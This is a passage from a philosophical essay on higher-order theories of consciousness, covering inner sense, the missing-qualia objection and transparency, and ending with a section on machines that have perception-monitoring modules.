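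Rosenthal's account also makes the comparison with the colours of vision ambiguous, because it distinguishes a tomato's red from the mental red of someone's seeing it. Sight makes her aware of the tomato's red by means of mental red. If inner sense works similarly, it makes her aware of mental red. Mental red is then what she perceives, like the tomato's red in sight, and not the means by which she perceives it. So if mental qualities exist, inner sense has qualities to perceive, and the objection must be that it has no further qualities by which to perceive them.

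### Perception without mental qualities

Some philosophers deny that there are mental qualities. Berger and Rosenthal count Armstrong among them because he takes perceiving to consist entirely of conceptual content. They object that such a view has trouble explaining how seeing something differs from merely thinking about it. Rosenthal is more conciliatory in his 2026 encyclopedia entry, where he concludes that a higher-order perception theory based on this view of perceiving is often very close to his own theory. The missing-qualia objection therefore has little force against Armstrong, who never claimed that inner perception differs from thought in its qualities.

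Naïve realists also explain perception without mental qualities. They hold that perceiving is simply a relation between a person and the things she perceives, and that the only qualities involved belong to those things. Berger and Rosenthal reply that this account is hard to apply to hallucinations, in which the person has nothing to be related to.

Byrne, a philosopher at MIT, argues from language. On Rosenthal's theory, anyone who consciously sees red has a thought about mental red, so mental red can't be hard to notice, and people should have a word for it. Rosenthal says they do, because "red" has one meaning for tomatoes and another for experiences. His evidence is that people call afterimages red, although an afterimage reflects no light. Byrne replies that people also say an afterimage is exactly the same shade as a tomato. If "red" had two meanings, this comparison should sound as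 odd as saying that a person and a low-carb diet are both healthy. He concludes that "red" has a single meaning here and that mental qualities, as Rosenthal conceives of them, do not exist.

If Byrne is right, Rosenthal's first premise is false. This would not help inner sense much, because Byrne favours a first-order theory. On that theory, seeing a tomato is conscious because it makes the person aware of the tomato's redness, and she need not be aware of seeing it. Byrne's argument is also not conclusive, since people might be aware of mental red without ever having needed a separate name for it. He finds that unlikely because people clearly have an interest in describing their feelings and perceptions.

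### Perception that nobody feels

Unconscious perception may be a counterexample to the claim that perceiving always involves sensory qualities. Someone with blindsight may reach accurately for a cup while insisting that she sees nothing there. If sensory qualities must be felt, her perception has none, and the claim is false.

Rosenthal avoids this result by allowing qualities that nobody feels. Berger and Rosenthal cite experiments on masked priming, in which a stimulus appears too briefly for participants to notice but affects how they respond to the next one. As they describe a 2014 study by Norman and colleagues, an unnoticed colour primed a conscious colour sensation only if the two matched in surface colour. Berger and Rosenthal infer that the unconscious state must have had the relevant mental colour. Rosenthal concludes in *Qualities and Consciousness* that an account of mental qualities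 can be based on their role in discrimination rather than on their being conscious.

If qualities can exist unfelt, any argument from what people notice is weaker, because inner perceptions are usually unconscious and might have unfelt qualities too. Rosenthal therefore needs his and Weisberg's argument from economy, that there is no good reason to posit higher-order qualities.

The evidence for unconscious perception is disputed. Byrne cites Ian Phillips, who argues that perception is always conscious. On this view, a masked stimulus may make later visual processing easier without the participant perceiving it, and people with blindsight may have severely degraded conscious vision and be cautious about saying they see anything. Byrne adds that some participants may misjudge or forget what they consciously saw. He thinks the issue is at least not settled in Rosenthal's favour.

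Phillips's view would make the missing-qualia objection much stronger. If every perception is conscious and has felt qualities, the same must be true of inner perceptions, and people should be able to find those qualities. But Rosenthal can't adopt this view without giving up the unconscious perceptions that his theory is meant to distinguish from conscious ones. Armstrong would have to reject it as well, since his absent-minded driver perceives the road unconsciously.

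The argument from economy is better, although evidence could overturn it. The priming experiment gives a reason to posit an unconscious colour quality because the effect depends on the exact colour. There would be a similar reason to posit higher-order qualities if people could distinguish their own experiences more finely than their thoughts about them allow, without relying on differences between the things experienced. Research on monitoring has not shown that they can. The closest case is telling seeing from imagining, because a person can see an apple or imagine the same apple. But a brain could separate those two with a single threshold, which is far simpler than a space of thousands of colours.

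### Lycan's limited comparison

Lycan accepts that inner sense has no sensory qualities of its own but denies that this counts against his theory. In *The superiority of HOP to HOT* (2004), he defends his higher-order perception (HOP) theory against Rosenthal's higher-order thought (HOT) theory. He holds that inner sense does not have to be like the outer senses in every respect, and that its similarities to them are enough.

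Weisberg and Rosenthal report that Lycan relies on two similarities between perception and awareness of one's own states. Such awareness monitors the mind much as perception monitors the surroundings. It also picks up more features of experience than people have concepts for, so Lycan thinks it must use the non-conceptual representations found in perception. Armstrong had suggested a related similarity, that a person can direct inner awareness at different parts of her experience, as she can look around a room.

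A monitor of the mind may also lack sensory qualities because its task does not require them. We use our eyes and noses to distinguish surfaces and chemicals, and the differences appear to us as colours and smells. Experiences do not have surfaces or give off chemicals. A monitor that only had to register which experience was occurring, and how strong it was, might need nothing comparable to colour or smell.

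Some of the likenesses do not distinguish perceiving from thinking, and if none did, Rosenthal's complaint that the analogy is idle would still apply. Weisberg and Rosenthal point out that people also use thought to monitor things, as when someone checks her own reasoning for bias. Higher-order thoughts occur spontaneously and outside a person's control, which could explain why her awareness of her own states seems like monitoring. Thought can also be directed, since she can turn her thoughts to her left knee or to Portugal. Of these likenesses, only the fine detail of her awareness is a feature that thoughts seem to lack.

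Kriegel, in *A New Perceptual Theory of Introspection*, looks for a more principled list. He thinks "perception" expresses two concepts. One concerns what perception does, including responding to things at a distance through dedicated organs with transducers and influencing beliefs. The other concerns what perceiving is like. Kriegel doubts that introspection is perception in the functional sense, though brain research could show otherwise, but he argues that some introspection is perception in the experiential sense. Lycan instead relies on the function of inner sense and gives up the claim that it has qualities.

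Kriegel starts from the fact that seeing a dog and hearing a dog are very different experiences, yet both are perceptual. What makes them perceptual must be something they share, so it cannot be a particular colour or sound. He suggests two features. The first is direct awareness, meaning that the perceiver is always aware of something without being aware of it through something else. The second is that perception presents its object as existing here and now. If someone hallucinates a strawberry, the experience is still incorrect even if a strawberry just like it exists on the other side of the planet, or was in front of him a year ago. "Here" and "now" have no look or smell, so Kriegel takes them to belong to the way perception presents things and not to what it presents.

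Kriegel then argues that introspection also involves direct awareness. A researcher once asked him to spell "elephant" in his head, and he imagined pinkish-white small capitals. Other people can know this only from evidence such as his words, behaviour, bodily changes, a brain scan, clues in the room or someone's testimony. He needs none of this evidence, and he thinks the best explanation is that he is directly aware of his own imagery. He also thinks introspection presents its objects in very nearly the same here-and-now way as perception does.

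If Kriegel is right about what makes an experience perceptual, the missing-qualia objection uses the wrong criterion for perception. Rosenthal could reply that sight and hearing do share a feature in his sense, because each has some family of qualities. He could add that a higher-order thought seems direct to the person who has it and can be about what is happening now. Kriegel's two features may therefore fit Rosenthal's theory almost as well as they fit inner sense. They also concern introspection, which is more deliberate than the awareness that, on Lycan's theory, accompanies every conscious state.

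### What non-conceptual awareness would be

Lycan's case now depends heavily on the idea that inner sense represents experiences without using concepts. This gives more weight to Siewert's complaint in *Consciousness Neglect and Inner Sense* that Lycan has not explained the idea clearly enough. Siewert also finds it unclear whether people are warranted in applying the idea to their own experience, though he does not accuse Lycan of leaving consciousness out of his theory.

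The complaint is more damaging when combined with Berger and Rosenthal's account of perception. They think that mental qualities already fill the role philosophers give to non-conceptual content. On their view, an infant with no concept of red or green can use qualities to tell the two apart, so they see no need to posit another kind of non-conceptual content in perception. Lycan can't adopt this explanation for inner sense, because he agrees that inner sense has no qualities, so he needs another account of how it represents detail without concepts.

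Higher-order perception might represent experiences somewhat as a picture represents a scene. Berger and Rosenthal find this comparison unhelpful even for ordinary perception, because its defenders disagree about what a picture-like representation is. Jerry Fodor thought such representations lack the kind of structure that sentences have, whereas Tyler Burge compares them to maps and thinks they break down into meaningful parts. A picture-like representation of an experience is even harder to understand, since it is not obvious which features of the experience its parts would correspond to.

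A simpler proposal is that the monitor has many graded states that vary with the person's experiences and guide her attention, whether or not she can classify the experiences. This would explain the notion about as well as many theories explain non-conceptual content in vision. It would not answer the second part of Siewert's complaint, because a person could have such a monitor without being able to tell this from her experience. To justify claiming that she has one, Lycan needs either evidence from the brain or a feature of her awareness that thoughts cannot account for.

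Rosenthal denies that fine detail is such a feature. People may have no separate concept for each shade of red, but they have comparative concepts such as *slightly brighter* and *slightly bluer*. Berger and Rosenthal claim that enough comparisons can identify any shade. Giustina and Kriegel reply that when someone introspects her experience of a particular red, she is aware of that specific shade as well as of how it compares with others. Their reply has some force. A decorator could tell a customer over the phone that a paint is a little darker than one sample and a little bluer than another, and the customer might identify the paint from that description without knowing how it looks. Rosenthal would say that once she sees the paint, the quality of her seeing supplies what the description leaves out. But on his theory, her awareness of that quality depends on how her thought represents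 it, so we can still ask whether the thought represents the specific shade or only how it compares with others.

### Whether thought is the only option left

For his argument by elimination to work, Rosenthal has to show that if awareness of one's own states is neither a desire nor a perception, it must be a thought. By a thought he means a state with conceptual content that the person takes to be true. Even if the absence of sensory qualities shows that this awareness is not perception, it does not establish that the awareness has content of this kind.

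The list also leaves out other kinds of awareness. Kriegel mentions philosophers who think that remembering an event makes a person directly aware of the past, in a way that believing it happened does not. Others make similar claims about intuition and emotion. None of these is a very good model for awareness of a present toothache, but they show that direct awareness need not be perception or thought. A theorist could also suggest that awareness of one's own states is a distinct kind of awareness.

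Giustina and Kriegel defend a possibility of this sort, which they call primitive introspection, in which a person is aware of an experience without classifying it as an experience of any type. They compare three people tasting pistachio gelato. Sara has eaten it often and recognises the taste at once. Sam has never had it, but he can classify his experience as a gelato taste, or at least as a taste. Sacha, their main example, has never tasted anything before, so he cannot classify his experience even as a taste.

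They also give everyday examples. Someone's first orgasm may be unlike any experience she has had before. Some meditators try to contemplate an experience without judging it. A person looking at an intricate mandala may classify her experience correctly and still be aware of far more detail than her judgement captures. The mandala is the most persuasive example because it requires only that her awareness go beyond her classification, not that she classify nothing.

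Giustina and Kriegel's other argument concerns how people acquire concepts of experiences. Some of these concepts are combinations of others, as *mild pain* combines *mild* and *pain*, but the simple ones must have another source. If they were all innate, a newborn who had never heard anything would already have the concept of what a trumpet sounds like. Giustina and Kriegel think people learn at least some of them by introspecting. But if introspecting an experience required already having a concept of it, nobody could acquire the concept that way.

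Sacha's case is a problem for Rosenthal's whole theory, not only his account of introspection. According to the theory, Sacha consciously tastes the gelato only if he has a suitable thought about his experience. So if he had no concept with which to form that thought, there would be nothing it was like for him to taste the gelato.

### What Rosenthal can answer

Rosenthal could say that Sacha has more concepts than the example suggests. Sacha knows what it is like to smell vanilla and to touch ice, and he can think that the new experience is more like smelling vanilla than touching ice. He can also think that he has never had it before. Both thoughts classify the experience, though not as a taste of pistachio. Giustina and Kriegel would say that these thoughts still leave out what is distinctive about it.

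He could also argue that having a concept requires less. Berger and Rosenthal mention a view on which the ability to infer one thought from another is enough, so infants and some birds may have concepts. If Sacha could recognise the taste in his second mouthful, he might have acquired a concept of it with the first. The concept and the thought might form together, although Giustina and Kriegel assume that he must have the concept before he can use it to introspect.

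Giustina and Kriegel consider another answer on Rosenthal's behalf, that people form concepts of experiences by combining other concepts. An innate concept of experience, combined with the concept of danger, might yield the concept of fear. They point out two odd consequences. An infant could not consciously feel fear until she had perceived danger several times. Someone who had never been afraid could also work out what fear feels like and imagine it in a zebra facing a lion. They doubt that Rosenthal would want this answer anyway, since it suits a view he rejects, that people are aware only of what their experiences represent.

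They find a different answer more promising. Sacha might think *this is occurring*, where "this" refers to his experience without classifying it. Their objection is that the word must carry some information. A man who points into the dark and wonders what is there can think *this* without knowing anything about it, but Sacha is aware of a definite taste. Giustina and Kriegel therefore ask whether his thought carries information about what having the experience is like:

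- If it always does, the theory is circular. For Rosenthal, there is nothing it is like to have the experience until the thought makes it conscious.
- If it never does, introspection cannot tell Sacha what the gelato tastes like to him.
- If it does so only when he introspects, the thought must change when it becomes conscious, since introspecting, for Rosenthal, means having the thought consciously. But he holds that becoming conscious does not change a state in itself.

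On Rosenthal's account of mental qualities, the taste quality exists before Sacha is aware of it, so a thought can carry information about the quality without presupposing that the experience is conscious. When Sacha introspects, he becomes consciously aware of that same quality. Giustina and Kriegel assume that information about such qualities is information about what an experience is like, which an unconscious state could not provide. Rosenthal can avoid the circularity by rejecting that assumption.

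This leaves open how the thought comes to refer to the quality. Someone on a boat can think *that log* because she sees the log. If Sacha can think *this* only because he is already aware of the taste in some more basic way, that basic awareness is not a thought. Rosenthal could say that the quality causes the thought directly, with no awareness in between. He would then have to explain why Sacha learns something from his "this" when the man pointing into the dark learns nothing from his.

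Even if Giustina and Kriegel's argument succeeds, it does not establish the inner-sense theory. They do not say that primitive introspection is perception, but compare it to what Bertrand Russell called acquaintance, a kind of knowledge of things that does not consist in knowing truths about them. Acquaintance, as usually understood, cannot misrepresent a thing, because the thing itself is present to the mind, whereas Armstrong's inner sense can misrepresent its objects, as when a man takes his fear for anger. Whether Sacha's awareness is more like perception or acquaintance therefore depends partly on whether he could be wrong about how the gelato tastes to him before he makes any judgment about the taste.

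## The argument from transparency

The missing-qualia objection depends partly on what people find when they introspect. Many philosophers think people find no qualities of inner sense because attending to any experience reveals only what the experience is of, a claim they call transparency. In Carruthers's example, a person looking at a red rose concentrates as hard as she can on her experience of its colour. She only attends more closely to the redness, which is a property of the rose.

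### Harman's tree

Harman (1990), in *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*, describes Eloise, who is looking at a tree. She experiences the colours in front of her as features of the tree and its surroundings, not as intrinsic features of her experience, meaning features it has in itself, regardless of what it is an experience of. Harman invites readers to look at a tree and try to attend to intrinsic features of their own experience. He predicts that they will find only "features of the presented tree", including its relations to the place they see it from. Counting these relations helps with Shoemaker's coin, since looking elliptical from one side can be a fact about the coin and the viewer's position.

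Harman was defending functionalism, not writing about inner sense. Functionalism holds that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. Critics had argued that people are directly aware of intrinsic features of experience, and that functionalism cannot account for these features. Harman answers that these critics confuse properties of the object of an experience with properties of the experience itself. An experience of a red rose need not be red, just as a thought about an elephant need not be large.

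Michael Tye, a first-order theorist, makes a stronger claim. According to Bordini's *Seeing Through Transparency*, Tye holds that people who introspect during normal perception are not aware of their visual experience or any of its features. They can attend only to external features, such as the colours and shapes of surfaces.

Tye's claim is about what people are really aware of, but a weaker claim is only about how experience seems. Gow defends the weaker claim for perceptual experience in *Everything is Clear*, and sets aside whether objects outside the head account for its felt character. Brian Loar argues in *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia* that experience is transparent but that this is compatible with visual qualia. The difference between the two claims matters for inner sense because, if Eloise only seems to find nothing but features of the tree, she might still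 be perceiving a feature of her own seeing and mistaking it for a feature of the tree.

### From the rose to inner sense

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the use of transparency against inner sense to Dretske and to Güven Güzeldere, who wrote the chapter *Is consciousness the perception of what passes in one's own mind?* (1997). Each outer sense has its own felt qualities, so one would expect an inner sense to have them too. Someone attending to her experience of a rose should then notice these qualities. She notices only the redness of the rose, so she probably has no inner sense.

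Rosenthal's dilemma about copied and new qualities concerns what higher-order qualities could be like, whereas this argument rests on a search for them. Rosenthal can't accept Tye's version of the argument, because he thinks that anyone who consciously sees red is aware of mental red, a feature of her experience. Daniel Stoljar points out in *The Argument from Diaphanousness* ("diaphanous" means transparent) that the argument, if it succeeded, would show that there are no qualia. It therefore suits first-order theorists such as Dretske better than it suits Rosenthal.

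Dretske still has to explain how anyone knows that she is seeing red. In *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*, Carruthers reports Dretske's answer that she recognises her experience indirectly, by recognising the colour it is an experience of. A person similarly learns her weight by looking at the bathroom scales, without perceiving the weight itself. Carruthers objects that her concept of the experience would then contain the concept of the colour, so she could not coherently think that this very experience might have been of something else. Yet people do seem able to think this. The objection depends on their really having this ability, and a first-order theorist may say that people who think they have it are mistaken.

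### Attending to two hands

Shoemaker's exercise, as the University of Notre Dame guide describes it, has three steps:

1. Hold both hands in front of your face and shift your attention from one hand to the other.
2. Keep your hands where they are, and shift your attention from your visual experience of one hand to your visual experience of the other.
3. Compare what you did in the two cases.

Shoemaker thinks people will find no difference. If so, either people cannot shift attention between visual experiences, or doing so is just shifting attention between the things seen. This counts against feature 6 on his list, the perceiver's ability to learn more about one object by shifting attention to it. He thinks beliefs are even less suitable objects of attention, because attending to the belief that it will rain seems to be just thinking that it will rain.

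Each experience in the exercise involves a different hand, so anyone who moves her attention between the experiences also moves it between the hands. A fairer test would use one object. Suppose a man looks at a coin in his hand and attends first to seeing its round edge, then to feeling it. Something changes, although the coin and its roundness do not. Shoemaker could answer that the man's attention has moved between other properties of the coin, for example from its colour to its hardness. But seeing and touching are both first-order states, so even if the man does attend to the difference between them, he has not found a further quality in his awareness of them.

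A person might also be aware of something she cannot single out for attention, and the awareness principle requires only that she be aware of her conscious states. O'Conaill (2022), in *Subjectivity and Non‑Objectifying Awareness*, says that we are each aware of our experiences as they occur, although they do not seem to be presented to us as objects in the way they typically are when we reflect on them. Critics have long complained that this sort of awareness is obscure or described only in negative terms. O'Conaill tries to describe it positively, as "feature-encountering awareness". If he is right, Shoemaker's exercise fails because it treats experiences as objects, and the awareness principle may still be true. This does little to help Armstrong, however, because his account of inner sense treats mental states as things to be perceived.

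### Begging the question

Carruthers rejects inner sense but thinks that the simple argument from transparency begs the question. The argument rests on the assumption that seeing a rose already has a felt character without inner sense, so that inner sense would have to add something extra. Inner-sense theorists deny this, holding that an unscanned perception of red can guide behaviour, as in blindsight, but does not feel like anything. On their view, inner sense makes the redness of the rose vivid in the first place, so there is no reason to expect a second vivid quality beside it.

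She also has to explain why nobody feels the inner perception itself. She can answer that a perception is felt only if a higher-order sense scans it. Inner sense scans the outputs of sight and hearing, but no third-order sense scans the outputs of inner sense. When people introspect, they can have thoughts about their inner perceptions, which makes those perceptions available for reasoning and report but doesn't make them felt.

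This answer applies to inner perceptions the same rule that the theory applies to other mental states, so it is not just an excuse. Armstrong already held that the last scanning state is not itself scanned. The theorist still needs some reason to believe that people lack a third-order sense. A modest reason is enough, because if the benefits of a second-order sense are hard to identify, those of a third-order sense are even harder to identify.

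The simple argument therefore fails against anyone who holds that inner sense gives perception its felt character. It is more effective against someone who thinks that seeing already has its felt character and uses inner sense only to explain how people know about that character. She can't say that the redness is felt because inner sense has scanned it, so she would need a different reason to deny that inner sense has felt qualities.

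### Carruthers's argument from excess content

Carruthers thinks that a better objection remains once the inner-sense theorist tries to explain why scanned perceptions feel like anything. He develops it roughly as follows:

1. The natural explanation is that inner sense gives our experiences a subjective aspect, just as the outer senses give the world one.
2. The difference between how it feels to see red and how it feels to see green must then lie in how inner sense represents the two experiences.
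3. An inner scanner has to detect events in the brain and compute from them which experience is occurring.
4. What it computes will depend on which events it is sensitive to and on the principles by which it works, as well as on the experience.
5. Its representation of the experience should therefore have some "excess content", beyond the content of the first-order perception.
6. A person who introspects should then find properties of her experience that are not properties of the rose. She finds none.

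The comparison with sight makes the fourth and fifth steps plausible. A mixture of red and blue light looks purple, although no single wavelength does. The hue depends on the receptors in the human eye and on how the brain compares their signals. A bee has different receptors and presumably sees the same light differently. If inner sense shapes its results as sight does, the experience should have some feature that comes from neither the rose nor the seeing of it.

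The lack of a third-order sense doesn't answer this argument. Excess content would be part of what the inner perception represents the *experience* as being like, and on the theory, that is what a person feels. It would not be a quality of the inner perception itself, which may well go unfelt.

Still, the fifth step does not follow from the fourth, because a device's sensitivities may leave something out without adding anything. Human eyes respond very little to ultraviolet light, so people miss patterns on petals that bees can see, but they do not see an extra colour as a result. An inner scanner might similarly miss some differences between experiences and otherwise represent them accurately. Its owner would have trouble noticing what it missed, since she has no other direct way to check.

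Carruthers's own theory also limits how much the argument can prove. He thinks a conscious perception of red has a second content, *seems red*, which "precisely mirrors" its first. The second content goes beyond *red* because it concerns an experience, but he does not regard it as excess. By the same standard, an inner scanner that produced only *seems red* would add no excess either. His theory still has an advantage because its two contents belong to one state and so match automatically, whereas an inner-sense theorist has to explain why a separate device adds nothing of its own.

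### A monitor that copies

She might explain this by saying that the monitor copies its input, like the mechanism for beliefs that Nichols and Stich describe in a passage quoted in MIT's handout. A mechanism that reuses a representation has little opportunity to add anything to it. A monitor of perception could put a copy of a visual state into a frame meaning *I am seeing ...*. If the monitor copied faithfully, it would also avoid the mistake Sturgeon describes, of representing an experience of red as an experience of orange.

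Nichols and Stich's mechanism has an easier task, however, because it only turns one belief into another. A visual state is far more detailed than any belief about it, and the monitor would need to hold all that detail. One solution is to use the visual state itself as part of the higher-order representation, just as someone quoting a sentence repeats it inside quotation marks. Nothing could then distort the content, because the monitor would not make a second version of it.

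That solution comes very close to Carruthers's theory. The visual state would represent both the rose and the experience, and the monitor would supply only the equivalent of the quotation marks, so there would be little reason to compare the monitor with an eye. Copying thus answers the objection about excess content, but inner sense contributes less as the copy becomes more faithful.

### Projection and Lormand's defence

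The theorist could instead accept that inner sense adds something of its own to experience, and say that people mistake this addition for a property of the object. David Hume gave a similar account of causation. After often seeing one kind of event followed by another, people come to expect the second when they see the first, and they mistake their expectation for a connection between the events. Brown (2018) defines projectivism as the view that we project subjective aspects of perception into what we experience as the world outside us. He says that phantom pains, after-images and hallucinations make the idea at least minimally familiar, and that projection straightforwardly explains transparency. If inner sense adds a quality to a person's experience of a rose, and she experiences that quality as being on the petals, she will find only the rose when she examines her experience.

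Shoemaker believes that experiences have qualia and that perceptual experience seems transparent, and he tries to reconcile the two without projection or inner sense. In *Shoemaker and "Inner Sense"*, Lormand gives reasons to doubt this solution and tries to defend both projection and inner sense against Shoemaker's criticisms.

Lormand's positive case rests on two illusions that he thinks are built into experience. Lormand (2006) argues for them at length in *Phenomenal impressions* and explains them in a summary on his page of papers. In the "image illusion", something in the mind seems to have the ordinary properties of things in the environment. For example, someone imagining a triangle may feel that a triangular item is before her mind, though nothing in her head has that shape. In the "transparency illusion", things in the environment seem to have properties that really depend on the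 perceiver. A coin seems to have one look from the front, another from the side, and a feel different from both, as if all three belonged to the coin itself.

Lormand thinks that inner perception best explains both illusions. If sight represents the coin while inner sense represents the seeing of it, a person who confuses the two could attribute the coin's shape to her experience, or the character of her experience to the coin. He also claims that the illusions occur in all clear cases of states that feel like something, but not in beliefs and moods, which he thinks do not feel like anything. In an imaginary condition called superblindsight, a person spontaneously forms accurate beliefs about what is in the blind part of her visual field, but seeing it does not feel like anything to her. Lormand says that she has almost everything philosophers have thought relevant to felt experience, except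 inner perception and the two illusions.

A first-order theorist can instead say that a person with superblindsight has lost normal vision and has only beliefs in its place, so the deficit is first-order. Because the case is imaginary, nobody can examine the person's brain to see who is right. The transparency illusion is an illusion only if looks and feels are not properties of the coin. Harman would say that the coin's look from the side is one of its relations to the viewer, and that the viewer correctly perceives this look as belonging to the coin.

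Another objection to projection is that it implies ordinary perception is constantly mistaken. Howell (2013) admits that such error theories are unpopular, but thinks they are acceptable under two conditions. We must have an easy way to recover our ordinary judgements about when someone else perceives accurately, and the errors in perception must not produce systematic errors in belief. He thinks a theory of perception can meet both. Someone who sees a rose as having a quality that really belongs to her experience can still correctly believe that the rose is red, and we can still say that she sees it more accurately than someone who mistakes it for a green one.

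People sometimes put sensed qualities in the wrong place. Much of the flavour of food comes from smell, but people experience it as being in the mouth. Anyone can discover this by pinching their nose while eating. If projection from inner sense occurred, there might be a similar test, such as a drug or an injury that switched off the monitor's contribution and made roses look different while colour vision stayed the same. Until someone finds such a test, attending to a rose cannot settle whether projection or transparency is correct, because both predict the same result.

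### Blurred vision

When a woman takes off her glasses, the page in front of her blurs, but the print does not seem to her to have changed. She seems to notice something about her seeing. *Nonphenomenal Consciousness* (Lormand 1996) includes being "blurry" among the qualities of visual images, and someone who believes in qualia will think the blur is a feature of the experience and not of the page.

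A defender of transparency can say that without her glasses, her eyes give her less definite information about where the edges of the letters are. On this account, when she attends to the blur, she is attending to the letters and finding that she can tell less about them. This also explains why looking at sharp print without glasses differs from looking at a watercolour with soft edges. Sight presents the watercolour's edges as gradual, but leaves open exactly where the edges of the print are. The account is reasonable, although blur seems more like a way of seeing than a lack of information. Brown says that projection can also explain blurred vision, without qualia in the usual sense.

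Blur supports inner-sense theory less than it might appear to. A monitor that registered how well a person was seeing would be useful to her, and it should register blur. But the lens of the eye causes the blur. Even if blur is a feature of her experience, it belongs to the first-order experience, and her inner sense would only detect it. Excess content would have to come from the monitor. Blur could therefore refute Tye's claim that people are aware only of external features, without supplying any of the qualities that are missing according to the missing-qualia objection.

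### After-images

Someone who looks at a bright red patch and then at a white wall sees a greenish patch that moves with her eyes. Although she knows that nothing green is on the wall, Shoemaker resists saying that she is attending to something in her mind, because that claim leads towards the sense-datum theory, on which the immediate objects of perception are always mental. If an after-image is a mental object, a hallucinated dagger would seem to be one too, and so perhaps would whatever people are immediately aware of when they see a real dagger.

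He says instead that, strictly speaking, there are no after-images. He calls them the "non-existent intentional objects" of sight, meaning that the woman's experience represents a green patch where there isn't one. She attends to the after-image in the same way that she attends to her hand, except that her hand exists. The University of Notre Dame guide questions whether anyone can attend to something that does not exist. Shoemaker could reply that a person can look for a burglar who isn't there, though looking for something is rather different from having it in view.

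The fact that after-images look larger against a distant wall than against a nearby sheet of paper favours him. A real mark would also have to be larger to fill the same part of the visual field from farther away, so the visual system seems to treat an after-image as something out in front of the eyes. Defenders of projection can explain this too, because they hold that the mind has put a subjective quality on the wall. On Lormand's view, the apparent roundness of an after-image might also be an example of the image illusion. But fatigue and adjustment in the visual system, not a monitor, cause the green patch. As with blur, neither reading implies that inner sense has a quality of its own.

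### Pain

Pain is a harder case for the transparency claim than vision is. People describe a rose as red, but not their experience of seeing it. When they call a pain "sharp" or "throbbing", however, they seem to be describing the experience. A dentist can also stop a toothache without repairing the tooth, which suggests that the pain is distinct from the damage to the tooth.

Shoemaker needs pain to be a perception of the body, so that attending to a pain is attending to a bodily condition. On this view, the throbbing is in the tooth, and the injection stops the patient from perceiving it. Phantom pain in an amputated foot is a misperception, like an after-image. This account works well for the location and rhythm of pain, but less well for other sensations. The guide suggests that an itch may be a perception of whatever bodily condition normally goes with itching. That could be true, but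 someone who attends to her itch learns hardly anything about that condition.

Unpleasantness is the worst problem for this view, because a cavity is not unpleasant in itself, and a person who does not feel it may not mind it. A first-order theorist can say that pain represents the cavity as bad for the body. An inner-sense theorist can say that the unpleasantness belongs to the pain and that people are aware of it by inner sense. The inner-sense reading seems at least as natural, and if it is right, transparency is false of pain. Even so, the unpleasantness is a quality of the headache or toothache. A person who becomes more aware of her headache may find that it hurts more, but she does not discover a second quality that belongs to the awareness.

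### Moods

A person can be gloomy about nothing in particular. If her gloom has no object, attending to it cannot reveal only properties of its object, so transparency seems not to apply. A defender of transparency can reply that when she attends to her gloom, she finds only such things as the heaviness of her limbs or the dullness of the street.

Lormand agrees that moods such as depression and irritability don't represent anything, but he denies that they have felt qualities. He takes a mood to be a disposition that makes certain desires, emotions and judgements more likely. In his view, what it is like to be depressed is only what it is like to have the bodily sensations, perceptions, images and inner speech that go with depression. When he sets these aside, he finds nothing left over. If he is right, moods are not a counterexample to transparency, because they have no felt qualities that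 could fail to be transparent.

Lormand considers the objection that awareness of a state can itself contribute a quality. Suppose a man has been depressed for weeks without realising it, until a friend points it out. His depression had already affected his thoughts and sensations, yet becoming aware of it seems to change how he feels. Lormand answers that the man has started to have conscious thoughts about his mood. He may say to himself "I'm depressed", or picture himself frowning, and the new qualities are those of the words and the picture.

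This explanation is plausible, but some defenders of inner sense can accept it more easily than others. Lormand can accept that people are aware of moods through thought, since he limits inner perception to states that feel like something. Armstrong extends inner sense to the whole mind, so he has to explain why it makes pains vivid but leaves moods without any feeling of their own. A critic may also ask Lormand why thought should be enough for awareness of depression but not for awareness of seeing red. He would answer that inner perception makes the difference between a state that feels like something and one that doesn't. First-order theorists can explain the same difference by saying that seeing red represents a property in rich detail, while depression doesn't represent anything.

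### The objection that survives

Critics cannot reasonably demand that people feel their inner perceptions, and the hard cases do not reveal a quality that comes from inner sense. The missing-qualia objection can still demand that inner-sense theorists explain their claim that scanning an unfelt perception makes it felt. They need to say how this happens when everything a person can find in seeing a rose appears to belong to the rose.

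If inner sense only copies perceptions, higher-order perception theory has little with which to explain conscious experience. An unconscious perception of red already represents red, and a copy of it in the frame *I am seeing ...* is another representation that nobody feels. It isn't clear why having both should feel like anything. Projection offers more of an explanation, since inner sense then partly produces the felt redness, but it depends on an error for which there is so far no independent evidence.

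Rosenthal faces the same demand. As Carruthers points out, a thought that one is seeing red differs from a thought that one is seeing green only because the perceptions differ, and they differed before anyone had a thought about them. Rosenthal replies that learning about wine changes how wine tastes. Beginners find most wines alike, but people who acquire new concepts for their experiences come to have much richer ones, so he thinks it reasonable to suppose that higher-order thoughts produce felt qualities in general. Carruthers answers that *smooth* and *fruity* are concepts of the wine, not of tasting it. He adds that showing what causes a felt quality does not explain what it is. The surviving objection is therefore no reason to prefer higher-order thoughts to inner sense, though it does help first-order theorists, who never claimed that awareness of an experience makes it felt.

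## Whether an artificial system with a separate monitoring module would meet the objections

Researchers don't yet know for certain which part of the brain monitors perception, or whether it copies perceptual states or adds something to them. Engineers who build a monitor into a machine can answer both questions about the machine from its design. We can therefore use such machines to find out how much the two objections depend on ignorance about the brain.

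### What a monitoring module would do

Imagine a robot that sorts fruit. Its camera sends signals to a network whose internal states vary with the colour of the fruit, and another part of the robot uses those states to choose a box. These are first-order states because they are about the fruit. The designers then add a separate monitoring module that takes the first-order states as its input and has no connection to the camera. The module sends signals that mean something like *I am seeing red, but not clearly* to the part that chooses boxes. If the signals indicate a poor view, the robot moves the fruit into better light before it chooses.

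*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, calls higher-order thought theory seemingly "engineer-friendly" because it provides a plan for building a conscious machine. Higher-order perception theory provides much the same plan, except that the module's output should be something more like a picture instead of concepts.

A common objection to the plan is that the module's states could not make another state conscious if they were themselves unconscious. Rosenthal answers that a first-order state does not inherit consciousness from the higher-order one. In his view, a state is conscious simply because its subject is aware of it, and people can be aware of things without being aware of their awareness, as in subliminal perception. An inner-sense theorist can give the same answer, so the robot would not need a second module to monitor the first.

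Researchers have built simple agents with modules of roughly this kind. For example, *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes MAPS, in which a second network monitors and evaluates the performance of the network that does the main task. The agents below differ in what their modules monitor and whether they use the result.

### Agents that model their own attention

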